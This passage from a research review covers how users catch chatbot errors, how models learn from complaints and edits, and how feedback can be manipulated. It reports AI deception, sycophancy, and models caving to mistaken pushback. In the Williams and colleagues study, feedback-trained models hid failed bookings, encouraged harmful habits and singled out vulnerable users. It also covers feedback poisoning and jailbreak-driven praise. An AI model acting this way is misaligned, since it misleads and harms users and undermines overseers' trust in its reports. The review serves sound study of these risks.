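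Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a setup closer to ordinary use. They gave 1,372 people seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Most participants could open a chatbot beside the puzzle, ask it anything and then answer as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot, GPT-4o, give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. Participants opened it on about half the puzzles.

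People who received a wrong answer from the chatbot adopted it 80 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 73 per cent of the time across all three. Participants without a chatbot solved 46 per cent of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71 per cent when it was set to be right and 32 per cent when it was set to be wrong. The researchers dictated the chatbot's answers, so the age of its model, GPT-4o, affects only how persuasively it explained them.

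In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents for each correct answer, a lottery entry and feedback after every puzzle on whether they had got it right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for those without rewards or feedback. Programmers get similar feedback when their code fails to run, but people usually get none when they ask for a fact such as the date of a treaty.

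People also judged their own performance poorly. In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, although half its answers were wrong. People given more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. A survey asking people how often AI misleads them would therefore miss many of the errors they had accepted. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) links this to tone. Human experts hedge, which prompts people to weigh their advice, whereas a chatbot shows few signs of doubt.

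On longer tasks, people's working habits are associated with how many errors they let through. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and keyboard activity of 77 people working with GPT-4. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts in the summary and 20 false travel details, such as admission prices. They also told the model to defend these errors.

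In the travel task, people who kept many of the errors typically copied whole paragraphs five or six times a minute. Those who kept few copied less and edited what they pasted. In the article and travel tasks, some participants spent time reading the instructions before turning to the model, and this habit never appeared in the groups that kept the most errors. But the researchers counted errors in the finished work, so a participant who left out a false price for lack of space scored as well as one who spotted it.

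Giving people help with checking does not always make them better at finding errors. *To Believe or Not To Believe*, a 2026 experiment, asked people to check AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Some used the full source document, some a search tool that picked out relevant passages, and some a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer. People with the passages worked faster than those with the full document and were about as accurate. People with the explanations also worked faster, but they trusted the explanations too much and were less accurate, especially on long answers.

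General warnings also do little. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising, improving error detection in three kinds of task. But a developer can't describe weaknesses it doesn't know about, which are the ones where user corrections are most valuable.

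### Who says something, and about what

Users who notice an error may fix it themselves and move on. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool, users gave clearer instructions at the start. However, they were less likely than in ordinary conversations to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points). The sample was nearly 10,000 conversations from January 2026, of which 12.3 per cent contained artifacts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI Fluency Index finds that polished AI output makes users less likely to check for errors*.

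One possible explanation for the gap is that polished work makes people less careful. Part of the gap may also consist of errors that users noticed but did not report, because a chat log contains only what users type into the chat. If someone runs the program on their own computer, finds a bug and fixes it, they have checked the work thoroughly, but Anthropic would see only a chat with no complaint.

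Even users who question the model may leave a misleading record. Some participants in the survival task hesitated, questioned the model and then accepted its false answer. In a log, that exchange looks as if the model cleared up their doubt. Blanchard and colleagues also describe an experiment in which adding explanations made people rate answers more highly, ask fewer follow-up questions and rely more on wrong answers. A developer who counted follow-up questions as complaints would have concluded that the explanations helped.

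Thumbs ratings are a more deliberate signal, but they can be misleading in a different way. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation will distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic at the time. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* gives the example of a person who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. Claude could distort the person's beliefs by agreeing without asking anything further, their value judgments by telling them what to put first, and their actions by writing an angry message that they send unchanged.

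The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filtered out those with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, which left about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each conversation from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. For example, letting a wrong statistic pass counted as mild distortion of beliefs, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. The researchers also had Claude check for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

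The approval figures come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. "Average" in the table is the share of all rated conversations that received a thumbs-up.

| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
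| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

The Decoder reports that milder cases were far more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, 5 per cent of those on health, and fewer than 1 per cent of those on software, which made up about 40 per cent of use.

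People tended to approve of conversations that put their judgment at risk. Approval fell once they had acted on the advice or adopted Claude's moral verdicts, but not when they had come to believe something false. This makes sense, since a person who realised the belief was false would no longer hold it.

The fall in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifier often identified a distorted action by the user's expression of regret, and people who have just told Claude they regret following its advice are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The evidence for value judgments is even weaker, because the researchers could not find a confirmed example on which to test that classifier. They did test the main grades against one person's judgments of 50 conversations. Claude's grade matched exactly 74 per cent of the time and was within one step on the four-step scale 96 per cent of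 the time.

Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so it cannot show which reply the user liked or whether they would have preferred a more cautious one. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area, so it is less likely to arise only because people rate personal conversations more generously.

The rated conversations were not typical of Claude's use. The screening model kept about 7 per cent of ordinary conversations and 22 per cent of a test sample of rated ones, so conversations with some personal stake seem to be about three times as common among those that people rate. The rated sample covers a longer period, which may explain some of the difference. It also cannot show what share of all conversations people rate, because it contains no unrated ones.

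The mix of ratings can also change over time. Disempowerment potential became more common in the rated sample from about June 2025, and the researchers could not tell why. One possible reason they suggest is that better models gave people fewer basic failures to complain about, so personal conversations made up a larger share of the feedback. A company watching its ratings could mistake this kind of shift in what people rate for a change in the model.

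Training on feedback need not pass on all of the raw ratings' bias toward disempowering replies. The researchers used a reward model to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its choices did not much change how common disempowering replies were. It did not reward such replies as strongly as the raw ratings would suggest, but it did not discourage them.

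### When users reject a correct answer

Shaw and Nave also recorded how often people rejected the chatbot's correct answers. The chatbot was wrong about half the time in their experiments, so a larger share of rejections was justified than would be in practice. The last column below applies the same rejection rates to a hypothetical chatbot that is right 95 per cent of the time.

| Experiment and condition | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected | Share of rejections that are justified, if 95% of answers are right |
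|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 20.2% | 13% |
| 2, no time limit | 19.7% | 25.4% | 6% |
| 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 32.6% | 27.7% | 4% |
| 3, no rewards or feedback | 12.4% | 20.0% | 8% |
| 3, rewards and feedback | 7.8% | 42.3% | 22% |

In the first row, 950 of 1,000 answers would be right and 50 wrong. People would reject about 69 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so only 10 of 79 rejections, or 13 per cent, would point to a real error. That share would fall further if the model improved and its users judged answers as well as before, so a company may find its users' complaints less reliable as its model gets better.

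The exact percentages will not carry over to chatbots in general. The right answers to these puzzles feel wrong, which probably led people to reject more correct answers than they would on ordinary questions. Some participants with a 30-second limit may have run out of time. Typing a different answer is also easier than filing a complaint, and people who file one may be more confident that they are right.

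Rejecting an error is easier than correcting it. Across the three experiments, people rejected about 27 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, but in about a quarter of those cases they replaced the answer with another wrong one. This hardly matters for detecting faults, but a developer who trained the model on the rewritten answers would teach it new mistakes.

A mistaken objection can also do immediate harm if the model gives in to it. Sharma and colleagues summarize a cluster of conversations about vaccines, HIV denial and alternative medicine in which Claude dropped its caution after users pushed back. The cluster was chosen for its problems, so it cannot show how often Claude gives in generally. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has found that flattery and undue agreement declined from one generation of its models to the next but did not disappear.

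When a model gives in to a mistaken user, the chat log contains an objection followed by an apology, as it would after a valid correction. A program that searched logs for successful corrections would therefore have to check the facts independently to establish who was right.

### Errors users catch and errors they miss

People are fairly good at catching code that visibly fails. Wen and colleagues found that incorrect programs a model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test an evaluator tried, and evaluators easily spotted common mistakes such as reading past the end of a list. After RLHF, incorrect programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator ran, and they were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In one case, the later program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58 per cent, but only the later one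 passed the evaluator's checks. Users will probably report crashes, but may well miss errors in a program that works on simple inputs and fails on unusual ones.

Contradictions are also easy to see. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and evaluators caught it. Ignored instructions are probably easy to see too, since anyone who asked for 200 words in French can see that they got 600 in English. These experiments do not test this, however, because they mostly used planted factual errors and faulty reasoning.

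The evidence that people catch errors about things they know is indirect. In the puzzle experiments, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers, and people who trusted AI more followed more. Several of the careful participants in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' study said they had a rough answer or outline in mind before using the model's text. Knowledge may therefore help most when people recall it before they read the answer.

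Plausible errors outside a user's knowledge are much harder to notice. After RLHF, the question-answering model invented more convincing evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer about academic publishing because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct", but the model had made up the statistics. The evaluator missed this even with the source passage to check against, and most chatbot users have no such passage.

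Users may not see flattery as an error. In the Claude conversations that risked distorting people's beliefs, the most common cause was that Claude endorsed what the user already thought. Claude rarely made things up. Users asked for this reassurance and built on it, so they had little reason to report it. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update had the same fault on a much larger scale.

Slow harms rarely show up in chat logs because the conversation has usually ended by the time they appear. Some users came back to say they should have trusted their own intuition, but Sharma and colleagues expect that many others never returned, and they treat their counts of actual harm as a lower bound. A company could learn more by asking users some days later how the advice turned out.

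Sometimes a conversation fails even though no single reply is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues cite a study in which members of the public used leading models to work out what was wrong in ten medical scenarios and what to do about it. The models did well on their own, but people using them did worse, and no better than people relying on their usual sources. The problem may lie in what people left out of their questions or took from the replies. A user who has left out the decisive symptom sees a sensible reply to the question they asked, and has no reason to rate it poorly.

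## Training experiments: what models learn from corrections

Many users never press a feedback button but do object in the chat, and companies store enormous numbers of these chats. Some companies already train models on such reactions. For example, Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains on users' responses to its suggestions. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn this way.

### Do complaints in chats contain usable information?

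Liu and colleagues looked for user feedback in two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. Most LMSYS users were comparing models on Chatbot Arena, while WildChat users shared their conversations in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models for everyday tasks. The researchers labelled every follow-up message in 109 conversations. They defined feedback broadly, including rephrased requests and requests for missing details. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth onwards. Little of the feedback was positive.

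Complaints mostly followed poor answers rather than refusals, which made up less than 3 per cent of replies and were no more common before a complaint than elsewhere. Praise was harder to trust. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the model for complying with improper requests. Many of these users in LMSYS were trying to "jailbreak" the model (get around its safety training) and used praise to encourage it. A model trained to repeat whatever earned praise would learn to go along with these attempts.

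Using a model to find the feedback introduced more errors. GPT-4o-mini found only 36 per cent of the feedback that people had found in the same conversations, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged were not feedback.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of complaints could improve a model. They had GPT-4o-mini write better answers for 20,000 exchanges in which the user had complained, once from the original question alone and once from both the question and the complaint. For comparison, GPT-4o-mini also answered randomly chosen questions. They trained two older, small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, to imitate these answers. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer and more complex questions from WildBench. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat.

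| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to questions that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three kinds of training, the one that included the user's complaint scored best on MT-Bench but worst on WildBench, where Vicuna scored lower than before training. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow those instructions less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required no complaints.

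The grading may also be wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that feedback does improve answers but that LLM judges often miss the improvement. To get errors with known corrections, they took a strong model's answers to 500 hard questions, mainly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had Gemini 3 Flash insert mistakes and write the complaints about them. There were four kinds of mistake: swapping a cause with its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, replacing a name, and reversing a logical condition. In one example, an instruction to delete inactive accounts was changed to delete all accounts.

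Two models then revised the answers with and without the complaint. With it, the large model (Gemini 3 Flash again) fixed 95.6 per cent of the errors, up from 86.3 per cent. The small model, Qwen3-8B, fixed 77.9 per cent, up from 42.7 per cent. In a further test, the complaints contained different amounts of information. (The paper gives slightly different figures for the small model there.)

| What the complaint contained | Errors fixed by the large model | Errors fixed by the small model |
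|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| That something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What was wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Even a bare "that's wrong", which contains about as much information as a thumbs-down, helped both models. But every complaint in this test was justified, so the result does not show how a model responds to an unjustified one.

The researchers also tested the models on 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The large model resolved 89 per cent of them when it saw the complaint and 70 per cent when it did not. The small model resolved 53 per cent and 26 per cent, respectively.

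A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. For some of the large model's pairs, only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem. In those cases, the judge preferred the fixed answer 54.6 per cent of the time for planted errors and 34 per cent of the time for real conversations. Otherwise it preferred the unfixed answer or called a tie. Revisions made without a complaint tended to change the style more than the content, and the judge seems to have favoured those style changes.

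Gemini 3.1 Pro had also decided which answers were fixed, but for that task it had read the complaint. It often recognised a repair with the complaint that it missed without it. Liu and colleagues' reward model showed a similar difference. It preferred answers written with the complaint to answers written from scratch 48 per cent of the time when it was shown the complaint, and 19 per cent when it was not. This supports using complaints to find faults, because they direct a human or machine reviewer to a mistake that a general check would overlook.

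The evidence for training on corrections is weaker. Gemini 3 Flash planted the errors and wrote the complaints, so the complaints were accurate and to the point, which users' complaints often aren't. For real conversations, "resolved" means only that the revision did what the user asked, even if that made a correct answer wrong. When people checked a sample of these verdicts, agreement was high for planted errors (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) but low for real complaints (0.24). Some of the judge's apparent mistakes on real conversations may therefore have been sound choices. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not train any models to test this.

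### One user's wishes and everyone's answers

Many complaints are justified but should not change the answer for anyone else. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. They had a model judge whether each real complaint contained anything that should apply to every future user with the same question, and only 47.9 per cent did. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86 per cent of them.

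Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, divide feedback more finely. They first break each message into separate points, since a user may correct a fact and make a new request in the same sentence. A point is a *fix* if every fully valid answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, such as a factual correction or a reminder of a word limit the model ignored. It is a *refinement* if only some valid answers would satisfy it, such as a request for a kitchen analogy. The model should learn nothing from points that are vague, contradictory or unrelated. In the real conversations they used, Qwen3-8B classed 19 per cent of points as fixes, 43 per cent as refinements and 38 per cent as neither.

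Their training method, SLIFT, separates fixes from refinements by adding two small sets of weights to a model. One learns the fixes as default behaviour. The other is used to judge, from each question and draft answer, whether an optional refinement would suit. When the researchers trained Ministral3-14B to treat refinements as defaults too, its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions exactly, was 67.6 per cent instead of 69.7. When they left out the training examples in which the answer should be left alone, the score fell to 57.6 per cent, well below the roughly 66 per cent it had before any training, apparently because the model had learned to make changes that nobody asked for.

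Li and colleagues also compared real feedback with the simulated feedback used in many experiments. They used another model to check whether each piece of feedback was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified the problem. Real feedback met all four conditions in 50.4 per cent of tasks, and simulated feedback did in 97.0 per cent. Matching the two sets by type of task narrowed the gap only slightly (54.0 and 96.7 per cent). Experiments with simulated users therefore probably overstate how quickly a model would learn from real users.

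Sorting corrections matters less for detecting faults. An engineer who reads "make it vegan" can immediately see that the recipe had no error, and may still learn that the product should have asked about diet.

### Training a model on its own second thoughts

Models can often use a complaint to improve their answers within a conversation, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next user. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) propose making it permanent through *self-distillation*, in which a model learns from what it would have written had it known the user's reaction. The method doesn't need ratings or a separate reward model.

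Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they said yes or no only. The training program takes the model's original answer and works out how probable the model found each token, meaning a word or part of a word, when it wrote it. Then it adds the user's objection to the prompt, with an instruction to use it as guidance, and has the same model calculate the probabilities of the same tokens again. Each token's score is

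log (probability given the user's reply / probability before it).

If the probability of the token "water" falls from 0.30 to 0.06, its score is log(0.06/0.30), or −1.61. A token that rises from 0.30 to 0.60 scores +0.69, and one whose probability does not change scores zero. The program then adjusts the weights so that tokens with positive scores become more likely and tokens with negative scores become less likely when the objection is not in the prompt. After this update, the model should give a yes or no to the next person who asks for one.

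The method can be much more precise than a thumbs-down. A low rating of Grok's answer about the Gaza photograph would count against the whole reply, whereas an objection that named the place could lower the score of "Iraq" without affecting the rest of the sentence. In examples from Kleine Buening and colleagues, a request for a more formal email lowered the scores of words such as "Hey" and "Quick". When the user's next message was about something else, such as a multiplication sum, the scores stayed close to zero.

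They trained several models on 14,000 WildChat conversations, drawn from a subset that other researchers had filtered for signs of feedback. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers in those conversations, so the trained models learned from complaints about other models' work. The table shows results for two sizes of Qwen3, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B before | Qwen3-4B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
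|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 51.9 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and code) | 9.0 | 7.8 | 14.0 | 15.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 | 7.9 | 13.7 | 16.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 58.1 | 58.0 | 62.5 | 63.3 |

The larger model improved on everything. The smaller one gained most on general requests but got worse at mathematics and code, perhaps because it was less able to work out what a complaint implied. Filtering the data also helped. When Qwen3-8B was trained on the same number of randomly chosen conversations instead, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on mathematics and code.

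Li and colleagues' later comparison was less favourable. They trained models on simulated feedback and tested them on new requests, using the MemoryBench benchmark. Self-distillation on whole messages raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 49.6 and lowered Ministral3-14B's from 49.8 to 48.7. SLIFT, which uses self-distillation only for the fixes, reached 55.9 and 53.2. These results support sorting feedback before training on it, though Li and colleagues designed SLIFT themselves.

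None of these benchmarks measures sycophancy, but another experiment by Kleine Buening and colleagues suggests that it should be measured. They simulated a user who liked short, casual answers suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 exchanges, and more than 95 per cent after 200. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. This is useful for matching a user's preferred tone, but the same training could just as quickly teach a model to agree with a user about vaccines. The researchers acknowledge that the method cannot by itself distinguish benign signals from hostile ones.

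### When the objection is wrong

The score does not depend on whether the user is right. Suppose a model correctly says that a photograph comes from Gaza, giving that token a probability of 0.90, and the user replies that it shows Iraq. If the objection lowers the probability to 0.30, the score is log (0.30/0.90), or −1.10. Training then makes the correct answer less likely for everyone who asks, just as it would make a wrong answer less likely.

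How far the probability falls depends on how easily the objection persuades the model, so experiments on whether models give in to pushback are also relevant to training. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with several kinds of pushback, such as appeals to authority or emotion. The models abandoned 42 and 43 per cent of their correct answers. When their first answer was wrong, the same pushback led them to the right one only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time.

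If a user challenges every answer, this does more good than harm only when

share of answers that are wrong × correction rate > share that are right × cave-in rate.

At those rates, challenging every answer would correct more answers than it spoiled only if the models started out right less than about a quarter of the time. Real users choose which answers to challenge, but their choices may not help much. In the example based on Shaw and Nave's puzzles, only 13 of every 100 rejections of a mostly accurate chatbot were justified. Given those 100 rejections, a model like these two would correct about two wrong answers and abandon about 37 right ones. This is only an illustration, since the figures come from quite different experiments, but it shows how a good model could get worse by deferring to its users.

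Models can respond better to pushback when they have room to reason. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) challenged four small models' answers to multiple-choice questions without giving a reason. When Qwen3-4B had to reply within 96 tokens, pushback left its accuracy unchanged or slightly lower. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43 per cent of its wrong answers, and its overall accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Self-distillation is closer to the 96-token condition, because the model rescores its old answer immediately after reading the objection, without first reasoning about whether the objection is true. Letting the model reason first might filter out some mistaken objections, although Lee studied replies in a conversation and not training.

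Larger models also give in, especially when the user presents an argument. *Who Flips?* (2026) tested seven frontier models by showing them a coherent case for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. They abandoned the correct answer between 17.5 and 97.3 per cent of the time, depending on the model. A correction may therefore be unsafe to learn from even when the user explains it in detail. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, caution against summarising such behaviour in a single rate of changed answers, because that rate counts both corrections and capitulations. Among the eleven frontier models they tested, one reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped correct answers without showing any work.

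Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Recalibration for Feedback-Based On-Policy Self-Distillation of LLMs*, try to protect training from bad feedback. They point out that ordinary self-distillation treats all of it as infallible and can make a model's performance collapse. Their method first checks whether the original answer was correct. If it was, the model learns from that answer and ignores the feedback. If it was wrong, the model learns from the feedback, but the program limits how much any one token can change. The limit is

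√(1 − the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible tokens),

which shrinks further when the model is set to learn quickly. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the limit is about 0.42. If it divides its probability evenly among ten tokens, the limit is about 0.95. A confident model therefore changes more slowly. That keeps training stable, but it also slows the correction of confident errors such as Grok's story about the Yazidi girl.

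The more serious difficulty is checking whether the answer was correct. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but no such check exists for the origin of a photograph or the safety of a drug. A developer may want users' corrections on these questions for that reason.

### Learning from edits and from stored corrections

An edit gives the model a better answer to learn from and not just an objection. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024), in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*, designed a method called CoRLL that treats the edited text as preferable to the draft. It does not assume that the edited version is perfect. If each edit closes at least a share α of the gap between the draft and the best possible answer, they prove that

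average shortfall ≤ (average noise + average ranking error) / α.

The shortfall is how much worse the model's drafts are than the best possible answers. Noise is how far edits fall short of the assumed improvement, and ranking error is how badly the model misjudges which version is better. The model can still learn from edits that close a quarter of the gap, but the guarantee is only a quarter as strong as for complete rewrites.

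Tucker and colleagues simulated the edits with an expert model, which sometimes replaced only the last five tokens of a draft. GPT-4 rated summaries from the model trained on these edits above the original model's about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a model trained on choices between two drafts. In a smaller test, the model kept improving even when about 40 per cent of the edits made the text worse.

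That robustness may not extend to real users. The simulated bad edits were usually the least harmful ones available, and different edits were unlikely to share a mistake. If 40 per cent of users believed the same false story about a photograph, their edits to answers about it would reinforce the same error instead of cancelling out.

Storing corrections outside the model is an older approach. In *Learning to repair*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2022) kept a memory of users' comments on faulty plans for everyday tasks, such as baking a cake, and trained a second model to turn the comments into specific changes. This method improved repairs by up to 30 points, but improved avoidance of similar mistakes on new tasks by at most 7 points. Applying stored corrections to new requests remains difficult. Li and colleagues tried six systems that retrieve earlier conversations or notes made from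 them. With both models they tested, all six systems scored below the unaided model on average, some only slightly and others clearly. Stored corrections seem better suited to questions that recur almost word for word, such as requests to identify a famous photograph.

### Training on users who can be manipulated

The best-known warning about training on user feedback comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024). In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they asked what a model would learn if some users rewarded it for harmful behaviour. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their tests. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, a second model rated its replies as those users would, and preference tuning on the ratings produced the model for the next round.

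They built four settings in which users might approve of a bad response, each for a different reason. In the first, users wanted support for a harmful habit. In the second, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user could not see the error. In the third, users were wondering whether to try something risky, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they wanted agreement with their politics. After a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use and violence, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the dangers of smoking, and agreed with extreme political views. The booking case closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of an assistant that hides failed installations.

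Not all real users would approve of such behaviour, so the researchers repeated the first setting with only 2 per cent of users open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged their habits while giving everyone else sensible advice. This still happened when the users' descriptions did not say that they were gullible. An audit of 100 random conversations would include only about two of these users. A model has less opportunity to target paid raters in this way, because it usually has no information about the individual who will judge it, whereas a user's own messages may reveal a great deal.

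Williams and colleagues tried two remedies, and neither was reliable. They first added examples of safe behaviour, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data. This barely reduced the harm to vulnerable users but improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without these examples, the tests showed no change in the model that had learned to target 2 per cent of users.

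They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every case. In the support and politics settings, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the model stopped lying about failures and instead tried to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A monitor that relies on user complaints would probably miss this, because users who have decided not to travel have nothing to report.

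Having the model write out its reasoning did not help much either. The reasoning almost never led it to avoid the harmful reply, and an overseer who read the reasoning would usually see the bad advice presented as good for the user.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so their experiments show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users, but not how many such users exist. The researchers call the smoking setting unrealistic. The models are also old and small by current standards, although training had similar effects on Google's Gemma 2, including the version with 27 billion parameters. They did not test with real users because deploying the model repeatedly would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

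Later and parallel studies have tested parts of the argument on people. Wen and colleagues showed that ordinary preference tuning can make a model better at convincing paid evaluators of wrong answers. Sharma and colleagues found approval among real Claude users for conversations that put the users' judgment at risk, which makes the assumption about misplaced approval more believable. But their test of Anthropic's reward model suggests that companies may avoid the worst of what Williams and colleagues observed if they balance user approval against other goals.

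*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studies misalignment that emerges when models compete for the approval of audiences rather than individual users. In all this work, the people giving feedback are sincere, even if they are mistaken or easily influenced. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) instead considers users who rate answers to plant false knowledge in the model.

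## Simulations and attack tests: how easily corrections can be manipulated

People can distort a pool of corrections without meaning to. For example, a partisan acting alone may mark down every note about their own party because they sincerely think the notes are wrong. An organised group instead agrees on a target and rates it together, sometimes through accounts that look unconnected. Other people rate an answer mainly to change what the model's next version tells everyone else.

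These threats need different defences, and outsiders have more trouble investigating attacks on training because AI companies rarely publish their users' ratings.

### A simulated crowd with known answers

Researchers cannot tell from real ratings who was biased or which notes deserved to appear, so Truong and colleagues simulated a crowd for which they knew both. They gave each note a true helpfulness and a political lean, and each rater a political lean and a degree of leniency. Raters were more likely to approve of notes that were helpful or shared their lean, with some randomness added. They tuned the settings until the mix of ratings matched X's, where about 60 per cent are favourable. They then ran X's published code on 1.84 million simulated ratings of 20,000 notes and compared the notes it selected with those that should have appeared.

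In a smaller test in which every rater rated every note, the program withheld only 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When notes had as few ratings as they do on X, it withheld 30 to 40 per cent of the helpful ones in the mildest case, with honest, unpolarised raters. It withheld over 80 per cent when some honest raters were much more lenient than others.

When the notes themselves were highly partisan, almost 80 per cent of those displayed were unhelpful. Yet the program rarely displayed more than 20 per cent of the unhelpful notes. Both figures are possible because most notes in the simulation were unhelpful. For example, if 200 of 1,000 notes are helpful, and the program displays 120 of them along with 80 of the 800 unhelpful ones, it displays only 10 per cent of the unhelpful notes, but they make up 40 per cent of what readers see.

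The researchers then added hostile raters, who marked down notes they thought helpful. Once these raters made up about 12 per cent of the crowd, all the notes that appeared were unhelpful, even though the hostile raters weren't coordinating. X's filter for raters who often disagree with the verdicts worked while hostile raters were few. Above that share, they had enough votes to change the verdicts, so their ratings no longer looked unusual.

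Hostile raters who targeted only notes with one political lean had to make up about 20 per cent of the crowd to suppress all the targeted notes. Notes with the opposite lean were unaffected. A much smaller hostile group could succeed when the honest raters were polarised or chose notes according to political lean. Across these conditions, between 5 and 19 per cent was enough to suppress 90 per cent of the targeted notes. Most of the raters that the filter removed in the targeted attacks were honest, and switching the filter off made little difference to the results.

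The simulation favored X's formula by placing everyone on a single line of opinion, as the formula assumes. However, it also put the formula at a disadvantage by applying X's basic thresholds for displaying a note without including all the safeguards X has added. It defined a helpful note by a number, so its results don't indicate whether the displayed notes would be true.

Nobody knows what share of X's real raters are hostile. Five per cent of the 1.15 million people who had rated notes by June 2025 would be nearly 58,000 accounts, far more than most groups could organise. But an attacker targeting a particular note only needs to control a large share of the people who rate it.

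### Small groups on the live system

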